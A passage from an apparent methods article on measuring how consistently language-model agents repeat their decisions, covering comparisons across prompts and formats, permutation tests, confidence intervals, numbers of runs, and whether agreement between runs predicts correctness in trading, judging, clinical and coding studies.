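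The quality of the choices is consistent with this explanation. Barton and colleagues ranked each chosen trade against the alternatives, and the average rank was close to that of random picks. If the models had little basis for preferring one trade to another, it's not surprising that their choices varied. Barton and colleagues also note that the agents' strategies were loosely worded, so several trades could fit the same strategy.

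The score is also strict. Switching from buying one asset to buying another counts as a change, just as switching from buying an asset to selling it does. Separate scores for the asset and the direction would show which kind of change was more common.

Barton and colleagues don't report how often the models changed their decisions when they could hold, so readers can't tell how much removing that option mattered. A better test would present each situation to the model several times with the option and several times without it. Researchers could then calculate agreement on the forced choices separately for situations in which the model usually traded voluntarily and those in which it usually held. If the forced choices varied mainly in the second group, they would be weak evidence of how consistently the model trades when it is free to hold.

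## Comparing decisions across prompts, formats and models

Testing a model on the same situations with and without the option to hold compares two settings. Researchers make the same kind of comparison when they reword a prompt, change the response format or switch to another model, usually to find out whether the change affects the decisions.

To tell whether a change of setting affected the decisions, we need to compare agreement between the two settings with agreement between repeated runs of each setting. Suppose that the two runs in the 200-day example, which matched on 86% of days, came from two different prompts. If repeated runs of each prompt also match on 86% of days, there is no sign that the wording mattered. If they always match, the wording caused all 28 disagreements.

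### Agreement within each setting as the yardstick

Suppose that in one situation a model chooses action a with probability p_a under the first setting and q_a under the second, and that all runs are independent. Two runs of the first setting match with probability Σp_a², and two runs of the second with probability Σq_a². A run of the first setting matches a run of the second if both choose the same action, so

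cross-setting agreement = Σ_a p_a q_a

Expanding the squared differences between the probabilities connects all three:

Σ_a p_a² + Σ_a q_a² − 2 Σ_a p_a q_a = Σ_a (p_a − q_a)²

The right side can't be negative, so cross-setting agreement is never higher than the average of the two within-setting agreements. It equals that average only if the two settings have identical probabilities. Dividing by two gives the agreement lost by crossing from one setting to the other:

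gap = average within-setting agreement − cross-setting agreement = ½ Σ_a (p_a − q_a)²

Agreement between two settings has to be compared with a baseline that includes agreement within both. Suppose a model always chooses "hold" in one setting, but in the other chooses "hold" 60% of the time and "buy" 40% of the time. Agreement is 100% within the first setting, 52% within the second, and 60% between the two. The between-setting figure is 16 points below the within-setting average of 76%. Comparing it with the second setting alone would make it seem that changing the setting makes the model more consistent.

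Two settings can often produce different decisions even when their decision probabilities are identical. If a model buys 30% of the time, holds 40% and sells 30% under both prompts, two independent runs agree 34% of the time, whether they use the same prompt or different ones. A researcher who saw only the 66% disagreement across prompts might attribute it to the new prompt, which had no effect on the probabilities.

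A dominant action causes the opposite mistake. Suppose one setting holds 90% of the time and buys 10%, while the other holds 90% and sells 10%. Agreement within each setting is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and agreement across them is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The gap is only one percentage point, even though the two settings always trade in opposite directions. Over 200 days, two such runs would both trade on only about two days. Comparing the frequency of each action reveals the difference, because the first setting never sells and the second never buys.

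The gap also makes moderate changes in probability look small because it squares them. With two actions, it equals (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of one action under the two conditions being compared. A prompt that raises the chance of buying from 50% to 70% produces a gap of only 4 percentage points. Researchers should also report the change in probability.

### Estimating the gap

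With five runs in each of two settings, there are 10 pairs of runs within each setting and 25 pairs across them. Also pairing each run with itself would inflate agreement within settings, creating a gap between within-setting and cross-setting agreement even when the settings don't differ. For example, if two fair coins were tossed five times each, including these self-pairs would give an average of 60% agreement within each coin and 50% across them.

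The researcher also has to compare the settings case by case, because two prompts can produce the same totals while making an agent trade on different days.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this approach to check whether commercial services were running the Llama models that Meta had released. A provider might compress a model to save money without telling its users. Gao and colleagues collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each service and from the released models, then added the within-setting terms and subtracted twice the cross-setting term. They measured the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both had the same character, because long replies almost never match exactly. Exact matching works for short decision labels.

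In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 services tested differed from Meta's release. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Gao and colleagues criticize audits at temperature zero because these check only the most likely token at each point. Comparing decisions at temperature zero has the same limitation. An agent might always hold under two prompts, even if at temperature 1 it would sell 5% of the time under one and 40% under the other.

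*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), which studies language models as facilitators of online discussions, compared five versions of the instructions and separately repeated the original version five times. The repeats produced identical decisions, so all of the disagreement between versions came from the instructions. But two of the versions warned the model against intervening too much, so some disagreement with the others may have been appropriate.

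### Rewording a judge's instructions

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured both kinds of agreement for 25 language models that judge text. Each model judged each of 880 items under two wordings, twice with each wording. In one pair, the first wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second asked whether it was "accurate".

The table shows three models' results when they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

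| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement with itself | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| llama3-8b | 66.8% | 100.0% | −33.2 points |
| deepseek-v4-flash-ds | 62.8% | 63.0% | −0.2 points |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 84.0% | 90.2% | −6.2 points |

Llama and DeepSeek have similar agreement across wordings, but for different reasons. Llama always repeated its rating when the prompt stayed the same, so the wording caused all of its changes. DeepSeek changed its rating on 37% of summaries even with the same prompt. Using a single wording would make Llama's ratings repeatable, though the choice of wording would still affect them. DeepSeek's ratings would still vary, so they would need to be averaged over several calls.

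DeepSeek's near-zero difference is weak evidence that wording doesn't affect it. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that when a judge often disagrees with itself on the same wording, rewording has little room to lower agreement further. In a pilot they discarded, a wrong sampling option lowered self-agreement to 86.4% and hid the entire effect of rewording. Running a judge inside agent software also made the effect look smaller, because self-agreement fell more than agreement across wordings.

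They therefore don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. This rule tends to remove judges with small differences. On coherence, it raises the average loss from rewording from 15.8 to 18.1 points. On the other three tasks, which offer two options each, the loss is between 3.4 and 5.7 points with the rule. Coherence has five labels, but that doesn't fully explain its larger loss, which remained the largest when they merged the ratings into two groups.

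Nobody independently checked that the two wordings in each pair call for the same judgment. If one wording implies a stricter standard, a judge that changes its verdict may be following its instructions.

### A permutation test for two settings

Even when a change of setting has no effect, the measured gap is rarely exactly zero. A permutation test shows how large a gap chance alone tends to produce. If the setting makes no difference, either setting could equally well have produced any of the actions recorded for a case. The test works as follows:

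1. Run each setting several times on the same cases.
2. Calculate the gap for each case and average it over the cases.
3. Within each case, shuffle the actions from both settings together and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
4. Calculate the average gap again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, with a gap at least as large as the real gap.

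Shuffling actions within each case keeps quiet days separate from busy ones. Moving actions between cases would also remove day-to-day differences unrelated to the setting.

Suppose that on one day all five runs under the first setting produce a hold, while the second setting produces three holds and two buys. There are 252 ways to assign the ten actions to the two settings, five to each, and both buys fall under the same setting in 112 of them. The p-value is 112/252, or 0.44, so these runs are no evidence of a difference between the settings. If all five runs under the second setting had produced a buy, only 2 of the 252 assignments would separate the holds from the buys completely, and the p-value would be 0.008.

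Testing many cases can make up for having few runs per setting. With two runs per setting, even a complete reversal on one case has a p-value of 1/3. A complete reversal on all three cases tested has a p-value of (1/3)³, or about 0.04.

The test doesn't work with one run per setting, because within-setting agreement can't be calculated and swapping the two labels leaves cross-setting agreement unchanged. A researcher can still test whether the decisions moved in one direction, for example toward more holds.

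### Removing the prose from a market report

Changing the response format can have a large effect even if the question stays the same. In the trading system of Jia and colleagues, the original format for Claude Haiku 4.5's replies included a market score from 0 to 100, the model's confidence, one of five recommendations, and several passages of prose, such as the arguments for rising and falling prices. A short format dropped the prose and kept the rest, which cut the average reply from about 2,100 tokens to 40. Jia and colleagues ran the short format once for each of 119 dates.

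| | Original format | Short format |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Scale in" | 113 | 59 |
| "Hold" | 4 | 60 |
| Dates with a usable reply | 117 | 119 |

The recommendations matched on 60 of the 117 shared dates, or 51%. The totals imply that 56 of the 57 changes went from "scale in" to "hold" and one went the other way. If the format made no difference, both directions would be equally likely, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a 56-to-1 split.

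Replies in the original format also agreed with each other far more than with replies in the short format. A second set of replies in the original format, with a corrected calendar, matched the first on 94% of shared dates.

The consistency of the short format is unknown because there is only one reply per date. The model might hold on the same 60 dates every time, or it might choose at random with even odds on every date. Agreement with the original format would be about 50% either way, but agreement between repeats of the short format would be 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. A second set of short replies would show which case is closer to the truth.

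The numeric scores barely changed between the two formats, with a correlation of 0.96 and an average difference of 1.65 points. When the software used the score to decide how much cash to keep, the format changed the amount on only seven dates. If it had used the recommendation, average cash would have risen from about 5% of the portfolio to about 7.5%. How much the format matters therefore depends on which part of the reply the software uses.

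Switching models changed the recommendations less than switching formats did. With the original format and extended thinking off, Claude Sonnet 5 recommended "hold" on only 12 of 119 dates, although its scores correlated less closely with Haiku's (0.87).

Jia and colleagues also asked Haiku to give a probability for each recommendation. On average, it gave "scale in" 49% and "hold" 33%, but it had chosen "scale in" on 97% of dates in the original format. Asking a model for its probabilities is therefore a poor substitute for running it repeatedly in the setting being studied.

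### Why voting first can mislead

A researcher with several runs per setting may want to compare only the most common action in each. This removes noise, but it can exaggerate or hide a difference between settings. The table assumes enough runs for the most common action in each setting to be the most likely one.

| First setting | Second setting | Agreement within, average | Agreement across | Agreement between votes |
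|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% buy, 45% hold | 45% buy, 55% hold | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0% |
| 95% hold, 5% sell | 60% hold, 40% sell | 71% | 59% | 100% |
| 90% hold, 10% buy | 90% hold, 10% sell | 82% | 81% | 100% |

In the first row, two nearly identical settings appear to disagree completely. In the second, the votes do not show that selling increased eightfold, and in the third they do not show that all the trades are opposite.

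Comparing votes makes sense if the deployed system also votes. The baseline is then how often two separate votes within the same setting agree, which requires more runs. Agreement between single runs would be the wrong baseline, because voting removes noise from the comparison between settings but not from the single runs.

### Models and physicians on fifty clinical cases

A similar mismatch affects a comparison between models and people. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options that favor different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes or preventing harm. In one case, the options are to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or to discharge them.

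Twelve models answered each case ten times at temperature 1, and 25 US physicians answered each case once. Chandak and colleagues calculated agreement from each model's majority answer to each case and each physician's single answer.

| Who is compared | Pairs | Share of cases with the same choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two models | 66 | 60–92% |
| Two physicians | 300 | 38–82% |
| A model and a physician | 300 | 28–76% |

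The models look more alike than the physicians, but voting removed the models' inconsistency and left the physicians' in place. With two options, inconsistency pulls agreement toward 50%:

Σ_a p_a q_a = ½ + ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

where p and q are the two probabilities of choosing the first option. Two physicians who lean the same way on every case, but each depart from their usual choice 10% of the time, would agree on only 82% of cases. That is the top of the physicians' range. Nobody asked the physicians twice, so the real size of this effect is unknown.

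Voting probably made little difference to the models' scores. On 82% of cases, the median model gave the same recommendation in at least 90% of its answers, so a vote on those cases would rarely differ from a single answer.

The ranges also exaggerate the contrast, because 300 pairs are more likely to include extreme values than 66, so averages are better for this comparison. If both options were about equally popular overall, the physicians' Fleiss' kappa of 0.244 implies that two physicians agreed on about 62% of cases on average. If each physician departed from their usual choice 10% of the time, removing that inconsistency would raise the average to about 69%. This is still near the low end of the models' range, so the models were probably more alike in their choices than the physicians.

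Decision-makers can make similar choices while having different priorities. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model and physician gave to four values, then used a permutation test to compare the variety within the two groups. They randomly labeled 12 of the 37 decision-makers as models, shuffling whole decision-makers rather than single answers because they were comparing groups. The difference was not significant (p = 0.69), so the test gives no evidence that the models' priorities were less varied than the physicians'. With only 12 models, however, it could easily miss a moderate difference.

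They also tested whether wording affected the models' decisions, and this time they measured a baseline. Three models answered the original cases ten times, and 3% of the answers differed from the majority. With the sentences about values reworded, less than 9% of answers differed from that original majority, compared with 23% when the meaning of those sentences was reversed, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment.

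The 3% is probably a little too low, because the same ten answers seem to have been used both to determine the majority and to measure disagreement with it. If a model chose between two answers at random, an average of about 34% of its ten answers would differ from their majority, leaving out ties, but 50% of new answers would. This may explain part of the small rise after rewording. It can't explain much of the rise after the reversal, because the same bias affected the reworded cases and the rise there was small.

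Another check removed the instruction to choose one of the two options. The median share of cases with nearly unanimous answers was 80% with the instruction and 77% without it. The models were therefore about as consistent under both prompts, but they may have made different recommendations. In the simulated surgery department, for example, the autocratic and avoidant chairs were both consistent but made opposite decisions. Comparing each model's answers across the two prompts would show whether its recommendations changed.

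Chandak and colleagues also repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer version of GPT-5.2, and the majority recommendation changed on 6 of the 50 cases. GPT-5.2's answers were not close to unanimous on 10 cases, so some of its majorities might also have changed in a second set of ten answers. Running GPT-5.2 again would show how many of the six changes to attribute to the new version.

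## How many runs are needed and how uncertain the scores are

A second set of runs will rarely give exactly the same agreement score as the first. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. The easiest mistake in calculating the interval is to treat every comparison between two runs as independent evidence.

### Two thousand comparisons

Suppose a trading agent runs five times over the same 200 days. All five runs match on 130 days, and four of the five match on the other 70. Pairwise agreement is (130 × 1 + 70 × 0.6)/200 = 86%.

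Five runs form ten pairs, which gives 2,000 comparisons over 200 days. For a share p of n independent observations, the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 86% plus or minus 1.5 points. But these comparisons are not independent, because the ten on each day come from only five actions, and each run appears in four comparisons. If one run buys while the others hold, that causes four mismatches.

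Neighboring days may not be independent either, because the same news or the same holdings can make runs disagree all week. The table shows how the interval changes with the unit the researcher treats as independent. The last row gives the interval if the score stays the same throughout each five-day week.

| Independent unit | Number | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comparison | 2,000 | 84.5–87.5% |
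| Day | 200 | 83.4–88.6% |
| Week | 40 | 80.1–91.9% |

Political scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) gives the example of US trade with Britain and with France. Anything that affects the US economy affects both figures, so they are not independent observations.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give a formula that accounts for this. They developed it for face recognition, where one photograph appears in many comparisons. For k runs on a fixed set of days, it becomes

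variance of the average = [2V + 4(k − 2)C] / [k(k − 1)]

Five runs form ten pairs, and the variance of their average agreement is 0.1V + 0.6C, where V is the variance of one pair's agreement and C is the covariance between two pairs that share a run. This average is as precise as one from ten independent pairs if C is zero, but only as precise as one from 2.5 independent pairs if C is half of V, the highest value possible for independent runs.

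A dominant action raises C because each run that takes it matches most of the others. For a single decision by the agent with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, treating the 1,225 pairs from fifty runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points, but the correct figure is 7.7 because many pairs share a run.

### New cases or new repeats

An interval also depends on what the researcher wants to generalize to. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from asking the same question again, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A researcher who cares only about a fixed set of questions can ignore data noise, but most evaluations are meant to support conclusions about other questions too.

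An interval for a model's score can be too narrow or too wide if it confuses uncertainty about new problems with uncertainty about repeated runs on the same problems. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write programs for 99 coding problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. Pooling a model's 495 results under one prompt gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99.

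Both errors have the same cause. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five. Trying such a problem four more times gives little information about how the model will do on other problems, but it does show that rerunning the same set would barely change the total. *Contain, Conform, Compare* (2026) found the same pattern in a small coding agent, which failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight. These two studies measured correctness, but an average agreement score behaves the same way.

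### Choosing what to resample

The bootstrap is a way to calculate an interval without a special formula. Software draws a new dataset at random from the original one, with replacement, so some items appear twice and others not at all. It then recalculates the score. For agreement, the procedure is:

1. Decide whether the claim is about new cases, new repeats of the same cases, or a longer stretch of the same sequence.
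2. Draw the matching unit from the table below, keeping everything that belongs to it together.
3. Remove any pair made of two copies of the same run.
4. Recalculate the agreement score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

| Claim | What to draw | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | Cases, each with all its runs | Few cases, or cases that resemble each other |
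| New repeats | Whole runs | Few runs |
| One long sequence | Blocks of consecutive days, each with all its runs | Few blocks, or disagreements that outlast a block |

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) drew cases in this way. It had 15 tasks with five attempts each, and each time it drew a task, it included all five attempts. The resulting intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those that treated the attempts as independent. The paper acknowledges that even these wider intervals are approximate with only 15 tasks.

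*PhysDesignBench* (2026) resampled tasks and then resampled the three runs within each task. For agreement, the second resampling is unnecessary, because the resampled cases already contain the variation between runs. It also creates copies of runs, and a run always agrees with its copy. With five runs, an average of one-fifth of the resampled pairs consist of a run and its copy, which would raise a score of 86% to about 89% if the researcher skipped step 3.

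*BC-Bench* (2026) instead resampled the overall success rates of five complete runs. It states that the resulting interval covers only variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks.

Some claims are meant to hold for both new days and new runs. For these, *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) draws days and runs separately and keeps every combination of a drawn day and a drawn run. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no exact bootstrap exists for such data. The pigeonhole bootstrap tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) explains that they can be much too wide if most of the variation is specific to single combinations of day and run, because the method counts that variation three times.

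Choosing the length is the hard part of resampling blocks of time. Short blocks break up long spells of disagreement, and long blocks leave few to draw from. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) tested the method on prediction intervals for time series, using a block length of n^(2/3), which divides 200 days of data into about six blocks of 34 days. The method still substantially understated the uncertainty when the series had a long memory, which an agent's holdings can create.

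### When only three runs exist

Three runs form three pairs. If a researcher redraws whole runs and removes copies, 22% of the resamples contain all three runs, 67% contain only one pair, and 11% contain a single run and therefore no score. The interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest of the three observed pairs, so if these happen to be close together, the result will look precise. (Kappa has a further problem, because it is undefined in any resample that contains only holds.)

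It is better to report the three pair scores without an interval. *ORAgentBench* (2026) similarly reports standard deviations for three runs of one agent as a description of those runs, not as confidence intervals.

Three runs can be enough if each decision is a separate call and nothing carries over between calls. One run's answers on Monday and Tuesday are then no more closely related than answers from two different runs, so the researcher can resample cases, and 200 cases give a usable interval. Three runs may not be enough when each run has its own memory, holdings or files, because its earlier decisions can then affect later ones.

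### More days don't replace more runs

In the example with 86% agreement, one run differed from the other four on 70 days. If it was the same run every time, the six pairs without that run match on every day, and the four pairs with it match on 65% of days. If each of the five runs differed on 14 of the 70 days, every pair matches on 86% of days.

Resampling days gives the same interval in both situations. But if one run was odd throughout, perhaps because an early trade changed its holdings, the next five runs might include no odd runs, or two. Testing the same runs over 2,000 days would narrow the day-based interval to less than one point either way, but only more runs would show how often odd runs occur.

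When cases are independent and calls are the main expense, more cases are usually the better purchase. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, show this for average accuracy with the formula

variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where n is the number of tasks, T is the number of runs per task, σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of one task. For a fixed number of calls, nT is constant, so only the first term changes, and it shrinks as n grows. Accuracy is therefore best measured with one run per task. Agreement needs at least two.

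The best number for agreement depends on how much the cases differ. Suppose that an agent always repeats itself on half of the cases and tosses a fair coin on the other half. With 600 calls, the 95% interval is:

| Cases | Runs per case | Interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 2 | ±4.9 points |
| 200 | 3 | ±4.5 points |
| 120 | 5 | ±4.9 points |
| 60 | 10 | ±6.5 points |

Two to five runs are therefore reasonable for an average over many independent cases, but a claim about a single decision needs far more. For the agent that holds with probability 0.80, five runs of a single decision give a standard error of 26 points. With fifty runs, the standard error is still almost 8 points.

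Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more runs than this for their score, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. For right-or-wrong outcomes, it is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa. They found that it stabilizes after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and after 32 or more on complex reasoning. Zhou and colleagues estimated the same quantity from two or three runs on half of their problems, with an average error of about 0.1 when compared with the other half. Using all five runs would have reduced that error only to 0.08.

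The formulas probably explain part of this difference. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the variance between tasks from each task's average score, without subtracting the noise that remains in those averages. If the true correlation is 0.50, their formula gives about 0.60 with two runs, 0.53 with eight and 0.51 with 32. Zhou and colleagues subtract the noise. Some of the extra runs may be needed only to reduce a bias that a better formula avoids.

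Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simple error formula that treats all runs as independent. They ran most models 64 times per question. With that many runs, and a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same question, the formula gives a confidence interval for new questions that is about 5.7 times too narrow.

### Rare actions need much more data

In the original 200-day example with two runs, when one run traded, the other made a matching trade 25% of the time. That figure is based on 20 trades, so its 95% interval is about 11% to 47%, even if the days are independent. The corresponding figure for holds, 93%, is based on 180 days and has an interval of 88% to 96%.

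The next table shows roughly how many days two runs need for an interval of plus or minus five points.

| Score | Days needed |
|---|---:|
| Raw agreement of 86% | 185 |
| Agreement per trade of 25%, trading on 10% of days | 2,900 |
| Agreement per trade of 25%, trading on 1% of days | 29,000 |

The second row represents more than eleven years of stock trading, and the third more than a century. For rare actions, a researcher has to add runs, test many stocks, or replay recorded situations in which the action is likely.

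### Ranking models from single runs

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* measured how much financial results differ between repeated runs. Six models traded 56 large US stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and 2026. When two runs of the same model in the same period differed only in the seed, their returns were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models' average returns were 8.7 points apart.

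The seed in this study determined the aliases, such as "S01", that hid the companies' names. These aliases don't seem to have caused much of the gap, because reruns with the same seed differed by 5.4 points on average. Small code changes between some of the reruns may have contributed to that difference.

The 5.2 points are an average over 54 pairs, but those pairs come from only 18 sets of three runs. Three of the six models contributed no pairs because they had one seed each. One of those three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the highest return in 2026, at 8.1%. The next three models returned 7.8%, 7.2% and 6.3%.

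If returns are normally distributed and vary equally for every model, an average gap of 5.2 points between runs implies a standard deviation of 4.6. When two models' true averages differ by 1.8 points, like those of the first and fourth models in 2026, the worse model would win 39% of comparisons between single runs. Even if the true averages differed by 8.7 points, it would win 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about five runs of each model for the 8.7-point difference and about 100 for the 1.8-point difference. These figures are rough because the spread between runs may have been different in 2026 than in the 2020 crash.

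A ranking from one run per model is therefore weak evidence, except perhaps about models at opposite ends of the ranking. The paper recommends ranking two models only when the gap between them is larger than the spread between seeds. This rule is sensible for small studies but too strict for large ones, because averages over 100 runs per model can be precise enough to separate two models whose individual runs overlap heavily.

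Success rates vary between runs too. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent's score from a single run on 500 tasks could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. In a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they estimated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

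Testing two models on the same cases makes smaller differences between them detectable, because hard cases tend to lower both scores. Wang estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two models have to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if their results aren't compared question by question. Comparing them that way reduces the required difference to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

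Wang considers repeats very valuable, while Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repeats would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%. The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' figure is for one model's score, where most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. In a question-by-question comparison, much of that uncertainty cancels out, and what remains is largely the noise that repeats reduce. The same approach works for comparing the agreement of two settings, by calculating the difference on each case and then resampling the cases.

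### Averages that hide unstable cases

An average also depends on whether tasks or steps get equal weight. Suppose an agent does one task with 5 steps, on which its runs always agree, and another with 45 steps, on which they agree 40% of the time. Averaging over tasks gives 70%, while averaging over steps gives (5 + 18)/50 = 46%. The first figure describes a typical task and the second a typical decision. Either way, the researcher should resample whole tasks, because steps within a task are related.

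Two agents can have the same average but need different treatment. In the table, each agent runs five times on 200 days.

| How the five runs split | Agreement on such a day | First agent: days | Second agent: days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All match | 1.0 | 130 | 165 |
| Four to one | 0.6 | 70 | 0 |
| Two, two and one | 0.2 | 0 | 35 |
| **Average agreement** | | **86%** | **86%** |

The first agent's runs disagree mildly on a third of days. The second agent's runs usually all agree, but on 35 days they are split across all three actions. A person could review those 35 days or look for what they have in common. Studies should therefore report both the average and the number of cases with each split.

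A case can get a low score by chance, even if it is no more difficult for the agent than the others. If an agent chose one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2 on all 200 days, five runs a day would be unanimous on about 66 days, split four to one on about 83 and split three to two on about 51. Running the agent again on the days with the lowest scores would show which of them are consistently unstable.

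## What agreement shows about correctness and reliability

One way to use agreement is to have a person review the cases on which an agent's action changes between runs, and to trust the agent on the rest. This approach assumes that agreement between runs shows that the model is confident, and that a confident model is usually right.

If "confident" means that the model gives one action most of its probability, the first premise is nearly true by definition, because expected pairwise agreement can't exceed the probability of the most likely action. The premise fails when the matching labels don't come from the model, as with default labels.

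Mehta asked three models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. The ratings had little correlation with agreement between runs and were nearly useless for spotting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement.

Testing the second premise takes an answer key.

### Two hundred questions with known answers

Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, for a total of 8,000 runs, all at temperature 0.7. The questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, and each model could search for documents, open one, and give an answer. Mehta called a question consistent for a model if its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used at least four.

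The last two columns of the table describe a rule that gives an answer only when three runs agree on it.

| Model | Accuracy: consistent questions | Accuracy: inconsistent questions | Accuracy: single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Questions on which three runs agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
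| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Every model was much more accurate on questions where its runs were consistent, which matches the results for GraphACM and Yagubyan's tool-sequence score on other tasks. But easy questions tend to produce both consistent runs and right answers. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy stayed strong for Gemini (a correlation of −0.49 between the number of sequences and accuracy), became weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each), and disappeared for Claude. The adjustment may be too strong, because Mehta measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models, including the one being tested.

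Consistency detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Mehta reports the best of several consistency measures for each model. They also don't show how much the usefulness of low-consistency warnings would differ between models. The majority answer was wrong on 72% of the questions flagged for Gemini. For Claude, it was wrong on 24% of flagged questions, compared with about 17% of all questions, so about three out of four warnings were false alarms. Agreement on the second action alone was close to useless for detecting wrong answers (AUROC 0.49 to 0.60).

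Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models. It barely helped Gemini, although Gemini had the largest gap between consistent and inconsistent questions. Gemini's runs often reached the same wrong answer by different routes, which a comparison of answers can't detect.

The rule also discards many right answers. The published figures imply that a majority vote would still have been right on 62% to 73% of the questions where the three runs disagreed. Some of those disagreements may be only in wording. Exact matching against the answer key accepted 43.6% of Claude's answers, while Mehta's more lenient matching accepted 81.5%.

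Taking a majority vote across the three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because many errors were the same in every run. On between 5.5% and 10% of questions, the model answered consistently but its majority answer was wrong. These questions made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Claude was the more consistent model, but disagreement between runs revealed a smaller share of its errors.

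Variation between runs can also change a leaderboard. Mehta drew one run per question for each model, ranked the four models, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of these simulated evaluations, at least one pair of models was in a different order than in the ranking based on all ten runs. Most of these swaps were probably between Claude and GPT-5 or between Llama and Gemini, because the models in each pair were less than two points apart. Every simulation used the same 200 questions, so the figure leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

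### The same wrong fix five times

Agreement was a much worse guide to correctness in a test of coding agents. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each based on a real bug report for a Python project. Each model tried every task five times, and the project's tests showed whether each patch worked.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks on which all five runs submitted and none passed |
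|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Agreement about whether to submit means little here because submitting is a dominant action. Mehta repaired the bug in ten tasks before the agent started, and every model still edited the already correct code in most of its runs.

The five runs on a task also tended to get the same test result, either all passing or all failing. For GPT-5, all five runs failed on 19 tasks and, based on the published totals, all five passed on at most 20. So when GPT-5's five results matched, they were all passes at most about half the time. For Claude, they were all passes on 27 of the 34 tasks with matching results, counting only tasks on which every run submitted.

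In one task, Astropy silently converted a certain kind of data, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. Claude read the report as a request to keep the conversion and add a warning. It took 30 to 50 steps in each of five runs, and all five patches failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five of its runs, in about seven steps each.

Mehta argues that such failures come from a fixed misreading rather than chance, because a model's wrong patches for one task resemble each other. For GPT-5, their average text similarity was 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from unrelated tasks. That is a weak baseline, since any two patches for one bug are likely to change the same file. GPT-5's average over all tasks was 0.29. If both figures use the same formula, this suggests that its wrong patches were about as similar as its patches in general. Similarity would then indicate neither failure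 nor success. Claude had the highest pass rate of the four models and the least similar patches.

A second model may not catch the first model's mistake. Eight of the tasks were never solved by any model, and on seven tasks at least three models each submitted five failing patches.

### Matching decisions with different work behind them

An agent may also look at different evidence each time and still reach the same decision. In July 2026, Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* tested two models on 100 synthetic cases, with each model handling each case three times. Half the cases were alerts about suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data. Dropping cases with an invalid record left 570 of the 600 runs.

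| Modal share of | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Sequences of tool names | 69.4% | 66.9% |
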